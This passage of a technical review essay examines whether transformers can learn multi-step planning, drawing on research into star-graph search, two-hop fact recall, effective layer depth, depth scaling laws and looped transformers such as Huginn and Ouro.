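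Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested this explanation on the original version of the puzzle, in which the network writes the whole path. He first reproduced the failure with 100 million freshly generated graphs, a thousand times as many as Xu and colleagues' small transformer had. The network failed even on graphs with two branches of four nodes each. He then made small changes to the training but kept the puzzle the same.

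Mixing graphs with different branch lengths made the task learnable, but mixing graphs with different numbers of branches did not seem to help. Picking the target from anywhere along the branch, instead of always from its end, also worked. This gives the network targets one, two and three steps away in the same graphs. A network trained on a kind of branching tree also learned to solve plain star graphs, although training on star graphs themselves had failed. Frydenlund argues that each successful change lets the network learn part of the task separately. None of these changes requires removing the Clever Hans cheat completely.

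The amount and the mix of data have different effects. Frydenlund's network learned nothing about choosing a branch from a hundred million graphs of one depth, and Saparov and colleagues' network reached only four steps after training on 883 million mostly easy graphs. Enough data may still teach a network to repeat a planning step, as the proposal hopes, but this depends on whether the data contain problems of gradually increasing depth. Anyone can generate such problems for star graphs, but for research problems or business plans, someone would have to know what an easier version with the same structure looks like.

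A good mix was not a complete solution either. All of Frydenlund's methods became less reliable as he added or lengthened branches, which agrees with what Saparov and colleagues found on larger graphs.

Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle tests planning. In one experiment, the network first had to list each branch's first node together with its last. It learned to identify both groups of nodes but usually could not match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the puzzle. Matching them only requires following edges, not choosing between options. He concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a branch from its scattered edges, and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general. His point about what makes the puzzle hard is fair, but it doesn't help the proposal much, because a planner also has to follow chains of consequences internally before it can compare where they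 lead.

### What real problems offer that star graphs do not

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the star graph is an extreme case. Theorem proving and programming usually offer partial cues. If the goal concerns primes, a lemma about prime numbers is more likely to help than a random one, and a partly correct program may pass some of its tests. These cues let a network improve before it has learned the whole method, so the ceiling in such fields could be higher or absent.

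The same cues also make shortcuts work, such as heading north-east in the mazes. A network that picks lemmas by their vocabulary may never learn to follow a proof several steps ahead. Similarly, Saparov and colleagues' network scored 99% overall on the random graphs but failed at five steps.

Games seem to provide a helpful mix of easy and hard problems. Chess positions include checkmates in one move as well as in three, and a Sokoban level can have one box next to its target and another across the room. This mix, which nobody had to design as a curriculum, may partly explain why Leela and the Sokoban agents learned to look ahead while networks trained on star graphs of a single length did not.

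Xu and colleagues also can't rule out that more training data would raise the models' ceilings. Cost limited them to 100 graphs for GPT-4o and 2,000 for the largest Qwen models. They think a large gain is unlikely, because the models fall from near-perfect scores to chance when the branches grow by one node, and because adding data did not help the open models. Frydenlund's results with 100 million graphs support this view for small networks. The question is still open for large models, and models newer than GPT-5.4 may get further than seven steps.

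### Words chosen ahead in ordinary text

Language models sometimes prepare for a later word without special training. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published earlier that year. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and examined its internal activity before it wrote the second. They looked at features, which are directions in the network's internal numbers that stand for recognisable concepts, and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

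Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it directly raises that word's probability, and if suppressing the feature early on changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. The second condition excludes features that become active in advance but affect the text only when the word is due.

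They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues from the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion seem to have combined to produce it. A good rhyme therefore doesn't prove that a model planned it from the beginning of the line.

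On short programming tasks, the same model sometimes did plan. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Before the model wrote the first word of its code, "digits", a feature for the next step, "sort", was already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model began the program differently, never sorted the digits and got the wrong answer. They examined 60 tasks that the model could solve and were able to classify 24, of which 13 involved planning and 11 did not. They could not clearly classify the other 36, partly because suppressing a feature sometimes turned the output into nonsense. They found no clear rule for when the model would plan.

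This is a weaker form of planning than the star graph requires. The model chooses a word, which can be several words ahead, and writes towards it, but choosing "rabbit" requires little more than the associations that it rhymes and that rabbits eat carrots. None of these experiments shows a model following a chain of consequences to choose a word based on the outcome. Ordinary text may also make this kind of planning easier to learn, because every line of verse or code provides an example, with the important word at varying distances.

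Gemma's plans could also be wrong. Nainani and colleagues compared the version trained to follow instructions with the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The base model solved all 11 tasks that needed no planning but only 7 of the 13 that did. In the tasks it failed, it was often planning towards the wrong word. In one task that required a mathematical formula, features for two continuations were active at once, and the model followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for that continuation, the model wrote the correct formula. A simple program that let the model complete both versions and ran the task's tests on each would have found the right answer without access to the model's internal features.

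## What additional layers do in trained models

Each layer in an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so what one layer learns is unavailable to the next. Suppose a language model has learned from two separate documents that Ana works for a company called Norvik and that Norvik's office is in Bergen. Asking which city Ana's employer is in is a two-hop question. To answer it without first writing "Norvik", the model needs one layer to turn "Ana" and "employer" into "Norvik", and a later layer to turn "Norvik" and "city" into "Bergen".

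If training stored both facts in layer 10, that layer can produce "Norvik", but the forward pass never returns to it to retrieve the fact about Bergen. To answer, the network needs a second copy of that fact in a later layer. The same applies to routines, such as working out the result of a chess move. For ordinary stacks, the data claim therefore assumes that enough data will produce all these copies.

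### Learning each fact twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this in an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to other entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on the single facts and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from combining two of them. They then tested it on two-hop facts it had not seen. In the easier test, both underlying facts came from the pool used to build the two-hop training examples. In the harder test, the network had seen the two facts only on their own.

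The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but its accuracy on the easier questions had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and that accuracy became almost perfect, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. On the harder test, accuracy was still zero after two million updates.

They found out why by swapping internal values between runs, much as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. The first five layers looked up the intermediate entity, and the last three looked up the second fact. The upper layers therefore held their own copies of facts, but only of those that had been the second step in some training example. The facts in the harder test had never been a second step, so nothing in training led the upper layers to store them.

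Another task supports this explanation. To say which of two people is older, a network also needs two facts, but it can look up both at once in the same layers because neither lookup depends on the other. After long training, the network passed the harder version of this test too.

More data of the same kind did not help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of entities but kept the same ratio of two-hop facts to single facts, the network learned no faster relative to how quickly it fit its training data, and it still scored zero on the harder test. Larger networks needed fewer updates but otherwise behaved like smaller ones. Raising the ratio did speed up learning on the easier test. A network trained on 18 two-hop facts for each single fact reached 96.7% on that test before it had finished fitting the training data, while one trained on 7.2 needed the long training described above.

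They attribute this to how much the network has to store. The easier pool contained 38,000 single facts. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything takes about 312,000 entries, whereas looking facts up in two steps takes at most 76,000, because each fact is stored at most twice. Training mildly penalises large weights, which favours the smaller solution, and a higher ratio widens the gap. Adding entities increases both figures by the same factor.

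However, a ratio of 18 is close to the maximum. Each fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, so the training set contained roughly 95% of all possible two-hop combinations. Even the ratio of 7.2 covered about 38%. A network might learn from fewer combinations, but each fact would still have to appear at every step where a plan might use it, and a rarely mentioned fact may not appear at all those steps in ordinary text.

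Training can also do some of the search in advance. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues withheld some people's ages and gave the network only comparisons between those people and others. Answering a question about two of them meant searching dozens or hundreds of facts about each for suitable people to link them. The trained network answered 99.3% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had worked out most of the missing ages during training, so it only had to compare them when it was given a question. This is amortisation again, and it worked because the network had trained at length on facts about those same people.

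### When language models answer two-hop questions

Large language models have more layers and much more varied training, but they still often fail. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 such chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step. For the other 243, it included only the single facts.

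On those 243, the models recalled the single facts, and they answered the two-hop questions well if they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to name the city directly, they did no better than chance. As in Wang and colleagues' harder test, the held-out facts had never served as a second step in training, and the copying problem predicts this failure.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to remove the copying problem. They reasoned that if the model stored facts in random layers, the marriage would come before the birthplace about half the time, so accuracy should still be near 50% if order were the only problem. To ensure the right order, they trained the marriages into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the spouse's name at layer 10 didn't help either, because what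 it learned did not generalize to new questions.

So having the second fact in a later layer is not enough. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to output the word "Hay", and Balesni and colleagues suspect that the internal representation that produces a word may not be the one that starts another lookup. They did not test this directly.

Changing where the facts came from did help. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document. This is fairly weak evidence that the model did two lookups, because Russ and Showing then occur together, and the network can link them without going through Hay. The model also answered some questions correctly when both facts were in the prompt. Attention can read the prompt at any layer, so the network needs no stored copy of the facts, but it still has to learn the lookup routine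 at more than one depth.

The clearest success combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama directly answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it succeeded on a little under a third of the questions for which it probably knew both facts.

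The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it. Perhaps pretraining text mentions Scala's creator in so many settings that the model stores the fact in several layers, in a form that a lookup can use. If so, data solves the copying problem for well-known facts, but models still need written steps for rare or new facts.

### What language models use their layers for

Two lookups need only a few layers, but large models have dozens. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the other layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B as it worked on school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed.

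Csordás and colleagues skipped layers and recorded the largest resulting change over all tokens, because an average could hide a rare deep computation. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half hardly changed the other layers, though it still affected the prediction of the current token. When they skipped second-half layers only at earlier positions in the text, later positions were almost unaffected. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities for the next token without producing results that other computations use.

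They also checked whether harder problems use more layers. If eₗ is the influence of layer l on later tokens, the average depth of the computation is

d = Σₗ l · eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

If a model used later layers to carry a longer chain of reasoning, d should rise with the length of the chain. It did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem, though the samples were small, with 20 examples per level. In one arithmetic example from a smaller Llama, all the numbers mattered up to the middle of the network and then stopped mattering at the same point. If the model had calculated step by step, the numbers for later steps should have mattered for longer.

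Csordás and colleagues tried to use the internal vectors of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to predict those of one with 14 billion. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. The larger, deeper model seems to do similar work in smaller steps.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the proportion of layers a model uses effectively stays about the same as models grow, and is no higher for harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of thought. A larger model therefore has more effective layers, but the Qwen comparison suggests that it uses them for finer steps.

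Still, deeper models are usually better. Csordás and colleagues found this across 132 openly released models, even after allowing for other differences in scale, so the extra layers must be useful in some way.

### How averaging makes extra layers useful

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most layers make rough versions of the same correction, and that the errors in these corrections partly cancel. The paper compares this with two other possibilities: that each layer builds more abstract results from those of earlier layers, and that the layers follow one smooth process in small steps.

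Researchers measured the angle by which each layer turns the vector in the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, a small model, the middle layers turned it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models the angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If extra layers added new levels of abstraction, the angles in the early layers of deep and shallow models should have matched. Consecutive layers also pushed the vector in nearly unrelated directions, so it doesn't seem to change smoothly from layer to layer.

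Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula to about 200 training results from Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models. The loss L measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = L₀ + a/m^0.98 + b/ℓ^1.2 + c/D^0.30

Here m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the error that no model could remove. The exponent on depth has an uncertainty of ±0.3, which makes it consistent with 1. If it is 1, going from 24 layers to 48 halves the part of the loss due to limited depth, and going to 96 reduces it to a quarter.

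If extra layers worked by averaging, the loss would fall with depth with an exponent of 1. Each of ℓ layers would supply 1/ℓ of the needed correction, with an independent random error of size ε/ℓ. Independent errors grow with the square root of their number, so the total error would be √ℓ · ε/ℓ = ε/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it would scale as ε²/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth process in small steps, the exponent should be 3.

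To check this, Liu and colleagues trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the 128 layers all shared the same weights, so that the network repeated a single step, the exponent rose towards 3 during training. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. Ordinary layers can therefore learn to follow a repeated process, at least when it is smooth enough for a few large steps to replace many small ones. A forced sequence in Go is not smooth, because changing one stone can reverse the result.

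The averaging explanation is plausible but unproven. Liu and colleagues say that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent, and imperfect training did produce an exponent near 1 in some of their small networks. The formula describes only average performance on text, as do Levine and colleagues' estimates of the best depth.

Layers may also form groups with different jobs. When Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group of layers seems to retrieve stored information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts "Seattle" from it. Adding layers would then enlarge both groups and make each job more accurate, but the chain would still be two steps long. This would weaken the claim that more layers can replace explicit planning, because a text model could keep improving with depth without planning any further ahead.

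The formula also implies different proportions from Levine and colleagues' earlier fit. If the exponents for width and depth are both about 1, the two should grow in proportion. A network with 770 times as many weights would then be about nine times as wide and nine times as deep, whereas under Levine and colleagues' estimates it would be only about 2.3 times as deep. Liu and colleagues add that strict proportion doesn't quite hold in practice.

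### Why late layers have little effect

Part of the problem may come from how layers add to the residual stream. Most language models rescale the stream before passing it to each layer, but add the layer's output to the unscaled stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through a simplified case in which each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, so the stream has a length of about √L after L layers. The fifth layer can turn a stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees, while the 101st can turn a stream of length 10 by less than 6 degrees.

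Training could compensate by giving late layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training methods penalise large weights. Sun and colleagues named the problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025). *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found in controlled experiments that, as expected, layers contributed less on average and became more redundant as networks got deeper. In theory, very late layers pass their input on almost unchanged.

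Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the rescaled input of layer l by 1/√l, so the hundredth layer receives a vector a tenth of the usual size. This slows the growth of the residual stream, but it also tends to shrink the late layers' outputs, so those layers may not gain influence. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the scaling did not improve three measures of how much a network uses its depth, and gives evidence that it concentrated computation in earlier layers. Networks that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their depth more.

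*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested several designs at up to 512 layers. The standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while the version with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. LayerRoPE, the paper's new way of connecting layers, had the lowest loss at every depth, although the 512-layer comparison used only one run per method. The depth at which adding layers stops helping therefore depends partly on the network's design. But a lower loss on text doesn't show that the network has learned to take more steps that depend on earlier ones, because the improvement could come entirely from better averaging.

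### Tasks that reward depth

Averaging can't replace a computation in which each step depends on the previous result. Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, built such a task from cellular automata. The network receives ten successive states of a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A hidden rule sets each cell from its own previous value and those of the two cells on each side. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules, and no rule in the test had appeared in training. The network must infer the rule and then predict the whole row one, two, three or four steps ahead, without writing out the rows in between.

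It would be hard for the network to predict a later row without computing the rows in between. A cell's next value depends on a five-cell window, which has 32 possible patterns. The ten states contain 180 examples of a pattern and its result, so the network can usually infer most of the rule. A cell's value two steps ahead depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible patterns, and there are only 160 examples. At four steps, there are 131,072 possible patterns. In practice, the network has to infer the one-step rule and apply it repeatedly.

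Rodkin and colleagues trained a separate network for each distance. With four layers, exact accuracy was 95% at one step, 40% at two and below 25% at three and four. Adding layers helped a great deal:

| Steps ahead | Effect of adding layers |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Accuracy levels off after 4 to 6 layers |
| 3 | Accuracy keeps improving up to about 12 layers |
| 4 | Accuracy remains poor even with 16 layers |

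Widening the network made little difference at any distance, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with shuffles. These results support the claim about layers, but each further step required many more layers than the one before, and the networks were small.

The same experiments also show the copying problem for a routine rather than a fact. When Rodkin and colleagues gave the four-layer network the rule in its input, it predicted one step almost perfectly but did no better than before at predicting two or more. So finding the rule was not the main obstacle. They also trained a network that could already predict one step to predict several. That failed too, although a four-layer network has little room for a second copy of the routine.

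*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning networks with up to about 1,000 layers reached goals that shallower ones could not. This is evidence against any claim that networks can't use hundreds of layers. But it doesn't by itself show that successive layers repeat a planning step, since a deeper network might instead have learned to judge more accurately which actions bring a goal closer.

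These networks seem to differ from language models mainly in what training rewards. In the automaton task, every example beyond one step requires a chain of dependent steps and has one correct answer. In ordinary text, several next words are usually acceptable, few of them depend on a long chain, and a model can keep lowering its loss by estimating their probabilities more precisely. More text of the same kind mostly adds examples that reward more precise estimates.

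Csordás and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems. These networks did use later layers for later steps. They used more of their layers on the answer when they were not also trained to predict the wording of the question, which is largely unpredictable. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly failed to produce this pattern, so the way a model learns to use its layers during pretraining on text may be hard to change afterwards.

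Extra layers don't help with every task that requires a chain of steps, though. Star graphs require one, but Xu and colleagues' small transformer gained nothing from extra layers there. A likely reason is that a network can lower its error by getting only some cells of an automaton right, but not by following only part of a branch in a star graph. Extra layers help when the task needs dependent steps and training also rewards partial progress towards them.

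Even then, the copying problem remains for a network whose layers each have their own weights. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their network reuse the weights of the first four, it began to pass the harder two-hop test, though slowly.

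## Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times in each forward pass. Once the block has learned a fact or routine, the model can use it on every pass, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to learn a copy in each layer that needs it. The looped model still has to learn the right routine during training, and each extra pass requires more computation even though it adds no weights.

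### One block, many passes

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens. Huginn predicts a token in four stages:

1. Two input layers, the prelude, turn the tokens x into vectors e = P(x).
2. The model fills another set of vectors, the state s₀, with random numbers.
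3. A shared block of four layers combines e with the current state and computes the next one, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). It does this r times.
4. Two output layers, the coda, turn the final state into scores for the next token, p = C(s_r).

Huginn stores only eight layers but runs the middle four repeatedly. With 32 loops, a forward pass applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

The block receives e in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small corrections and needs the data for each one. In a maze, e would hold the walls and the state would hold the squares marked so far. The researchers randomly varied the number of loops during training, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with fewer or more. Such a model can also use more loops on a hard token than on an easy one.

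Ouro, the other well-known example, has no prelude or coda and runs its whole stack of layers four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and reports that they match ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. It attributes this to better use of knowledge, since the looped models did not store more knowledge than ordinary ones. But running 2.6 billion weights four times takes roughly as much computation per token as running an ordinary model with 10 billion weights, so looping mainly saves memory.

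Sharing weights can also make training less stable. Suppose a block runs eight times and each run produces the same correction to a weight. The weight changes by the sum of all eight corrections, and that change affects all eight runs. In the worst case, the output shifts by 64 units, compared with 8 if each run had its own weights. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect and proposes reducing each layer's initial contribution more sharply as the number of loops grows. In small language models, this rule lowered the loss at every loop count above one and made almost no difference without looping.

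### Depth without extra weights

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning needs more weights or only more steps. It compared looped networks with ordinary networks that had either the same number of stored layers or separate layers for every pass.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
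| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% |
| Following 32 links through a string of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
| Arithmetic problems written in symbols | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

Guessing scores at least 25% on the second task and 14% on the third. The looped network needed an eighth to a twelfth as many layer weights as the other network on the arithmetic tasks, and a sixth as many on the letters task. It followed 32 links in six passes, presumably by joining links it had already found, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method.

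These tasks all repeat a short procedure, which suits looping, so Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of varied text. An ordinary model had 24 layers and about a billion weights, and the looped models reached the same depth by repeating blocks of 4 to 12 layers. The looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but on reasoning tasks they came much closer to the ordinary model and sometimes beat it. This is probably because storing facts takes weights, which looping doesn't add, while a procedure can be repeated with the same weights.

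Accuracy kept rising with more loops, but it grew with the logarithm of the effective depth, so each doubling of the depth added about the same amount. Saunshi and colleagues also got some of the benefit without looping by training ordinary models with a penalty that made the layers more alike. This improved reasoning without making text prediction worse. Apparently, this kind of training can lead an ordinary stack of layers to learn more repeatable steps.

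They also proved that a looped model can in theory reproduce T steps of written reasoning with T loops.

### How much one more loop is worth

A developer with a fixed training budget can use computation to run the same layers repeatedly or to run more separate layers. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) used 116 training runs to measure how much repeating a layer helps compared with adding a separate one. Every network applied 20 layers per forward pass, counting repeats. The ordinary networks had 20 separate layers. The looped networks had two input layers, two output layers and a shared block that accounted for the other 16 applications in one of three ways: eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. All four designs therefore needed almost the same computation per token at a given width.

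The researchers trained networks of different widths at six compute budgets and fitted one formula to all the results:

L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

- L is the validation loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text held back from training.
- E is the loss that no model could remove.
- N_once is the number of weights that each forward pass uses once, in the input and output layers.
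- N_rec is the number of weights in the shared block, and r is how many times the block runs.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- A, B, α and β are constants that set how quickly more weights and more data reduce the loss.
- φ is the recurrence-equivalence exponent, which measures how much the repeated runs are worth.

If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore as good as having 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks, and running it eight times is as good as having about 2.6.

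An ordinary 20-layer network with a billion weights has about 50 million weights per layer. The version looped four times stores eight layers, or about 400 million weights, plus a small component that mixes the input back in, for a total of 410 million. Its four input and output layers count as one ordinary layer each, and its four shared layers count as 1.9 each, so together they are worth 4 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.6 layers, or about 580 million weights. The looped network still applies 20 layers to every token, so training it takes as much computation per token as training the ordinary billion-weight network. By this measure, a developer with enough memory should train an ordinary 580-million-weight network instead and use the saved computation elsewhere.

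Schwethelm and colleagues found that, at equal compute, networks looped four times had a validation loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary ones at every budget in their main experiment. They then trained one pair of networks with about 20 times the largest of those budgets, and the gap was 0.061. All of these budgets were small compared with those of commercial language models, but the gap didn't shrink as the budgets increased.

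### Changing the value of a loop

The exponent depends on how the network is built and trained. Training normally traces each error backwards through every layer the network applied. In a looped network, developers often save computation by tracing errors through only the last few loops, which is called truncated backpropagation. Huginn's training used only the last eight loops.

Schwethelm and colleagues tried this with the last half of the loops. It saved about 30% of the training computation per token, so the same budget covered about 30% more text, and the validation loss fell. However, φ also dropped from 0.45 to 0.38. (The starting value is slightly different because they repeated the experiment only at the four smaller budgets.) The extra text improved the models, but each loop became less useful, probably because the early loops no longer received direct corrections. In the worked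 example, an exponent of 0.38 would make the 410-million-weight model equivalent to one with about 540 million weights instead of 580 million.

Hyperconnections instead raised φ to 0.65, which would make the same model worth about 690 million weights. They replace the single stream of vectors between loops with several parallel ones (two in this experiment), and training sets how strongly each loop reads from, mixes and writes to them. Schwethelm and colleagues didn't add hyperconnections to the ordinary networks, so the increase may be overstated, though they expect the difference to be modest.

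Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that looping could save compute if the number of loops increased during training. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, an ordinary transformer needed 1.36 times as much compute as the looped one to reach the same loss. But much of this advantage seems to have come from other changes. Rescaling the activations passed between blocks and adding the input back gave an ordinary network a 1.25-fold advantage without any looping. Giving each added pass its own weights produced a larger advantage than looping, at 1.55-fold.

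Chen and colleagues found looping more useful when data was limited. They trained on the same 100 million tokens ten times, which makes large networks memorise the text. Looping added depth without adding weights, and the looped model matched the best loss of an ordinary transformer with 2.2 times less compute. This could help a developer who has run out of new text, but it is not evidence that more data can replace search and planning.

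### Why validation loss may understate reasoning

Validation loss mostly reflects tokens that don't take many steps to predict, including many that depend on stored facts. A looped model could therefore become much better at multi-step problems while its average loss improved only slightly.

Schwethelm and colleagues checked this by fitting φ separately for different kinds of questions. φ was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for questions about a passage in the prompt, compared with 0.46 for text in general. For mathematics and simple reasoning problems, results differed no more between designs than between repeated runs. The researchers consider the effect on reasoning unresolved.

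In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained larger models and found a clearer pattern. Their looped models stored 28 layers and reused them to reach 112 layer applications. One repeated the whole stack, as Ouro does, and another repeated only the middle layers, as Huginn does. All of them trained on 336 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | 28 layers, no loop | Whole stack looped | Middle looped | 112 separate layers |
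|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

On GSM8K, looping the middle layers gave 94% of the improvement gained by adding 84 separate layers, but it gave only 57% on MATH500 and 25% on TriviaQA. Looping only the middle layers also worked much better in mathematics than looping the whole stack, perhaps because the shared layers could specialise in refining the state while the others handled input and output.

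Huang and colleagues then trained models that use only some of their weights for each token. The looped version stored a quarter as many weights as an ordinary 112-layer model and took the same compute to train and run, yet it beat that model on GSM8K and matched it on MATH500. The exponent of 0.46 therefore probably understates how well looping works for some kinds of reasoning, though benchmark scores don't establish what the loops compute.

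### What happens in each loop

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small networks on a task where the correct result of every step is known. Each prompt listed the connections of a ring of 16 nodes in random order, a starting node, and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The network had to name the node where the walk ended. Training began with single hops and gradually added longer walks, so it included the kind of easier examples that helped with star graphs.

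A looped network that ran one block of four layers eight times learned every walk in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer network, with eight times as many weights, failed in all five under the same settings. When Sesodia and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the weights, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs. At a still lower rate, each design succeeded only once. So the ordinary network could represent the procedure, but the looped one learned it under a wider range of conditions. Sharing weights may not explain the whole difference, because only the looped networks started with some weights at zero.

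Neither design was reliable on a ring of 32 nodes, where going the other way around no longer shortens the longer walks. The ordinary network never handled more than one hop in three runs. The looped network handled six hops in one run, one in another, and none in the third.

Sesodia and colleagues then used probes to see when the nodes along an eight-hop walk became readable inside the smaller-ring networks. A two-layer block with 16 loops took about one hop per loop in two of the three runs they examined, and finished by the twelfth loop. An eight-layer block with four loops took several hops per loop. In the ordinary network that had learned the task, almost nothing was readable until about layer 25, and then the intermediate nodes and the answer became readable within a few layers.

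To test whether the looped network used these intermediate nodes, researchers replaced its state with the state from a walk that began elsewhere on the same ring. When they did this after enough loops, the network completed the other walk and gave that walk's answer. This is good evidence that the network learned a step and repeats it, but the step only follows connections, and a planner would also have to choose among them.

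Huginn shows less sign of working this way. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined its state after each loop on arithmetic problems, with written reasoning suppressed, and found little evidence that intermediate results appeared in order. Even with more loops, Huginn was less accurate on GSM8K than when it wrote out its reasoning.

Part of the explanation may be that the researchers read Huginn's state through its output stage and didn't train probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' networks, the output stage missed steps that probes detected. Huginn's training may also matter, since the number of loops varied and the early ones often received no direct correction. The type of data may matter too, because ordinary text, unlike a walk around a ring, rarely has one correct result for each step.

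### Adding loops after training

A search program can look further ahead when it has more time. A looped network would have the same advantage if it could use extra loops to solve longer problems than it trained on.

Huginn does improve with more loops, up to an amount of computation that Geiping and colleagues equate to that of a 50-billion-weight model. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) gives the upper end of this range as 50 loops. That is more than the training average of 32, but training sometimes used far more loops, so Huginn is not clearly going beyond its training here. Its accuracy stops improving sooner on questions that need little reasoning than on GSM8K problems.

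Schwethelm and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that useful depth stays close to the depth used in training. They cite a formula that Prairie and colleagues fitted to their looped model, Parcae:

L(T) = L_∞ + Z · exp(−zT/μ)

Here T is the number of loops in use, μ is the average number in training, L_∞ is the loss that remains however many loops the model runs, and Z and z are fitted constants. Each additional loop reduces the loss by less, and the curve is nearly flat once T reaches about μ. Ouro reportedly also did not improve when run for more loops than it was trained with.

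Extra loops can even ruin a correct answer. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that after eight loops, the smaller Ouro model's accuracy on GSM8K had dropped by about 20% from its peak. They studied the problem in a one-layer network that had learned to add four-digit numbers with four loops. When the network rescaled only the vectors entering each operation, it stayed accurate for a few extra loops, but the numbers in its state kept growing until accuracy collapsed. When it rescaled the whole stream, the numbers stayed within bounds but settled into a state that gave wrong answers.

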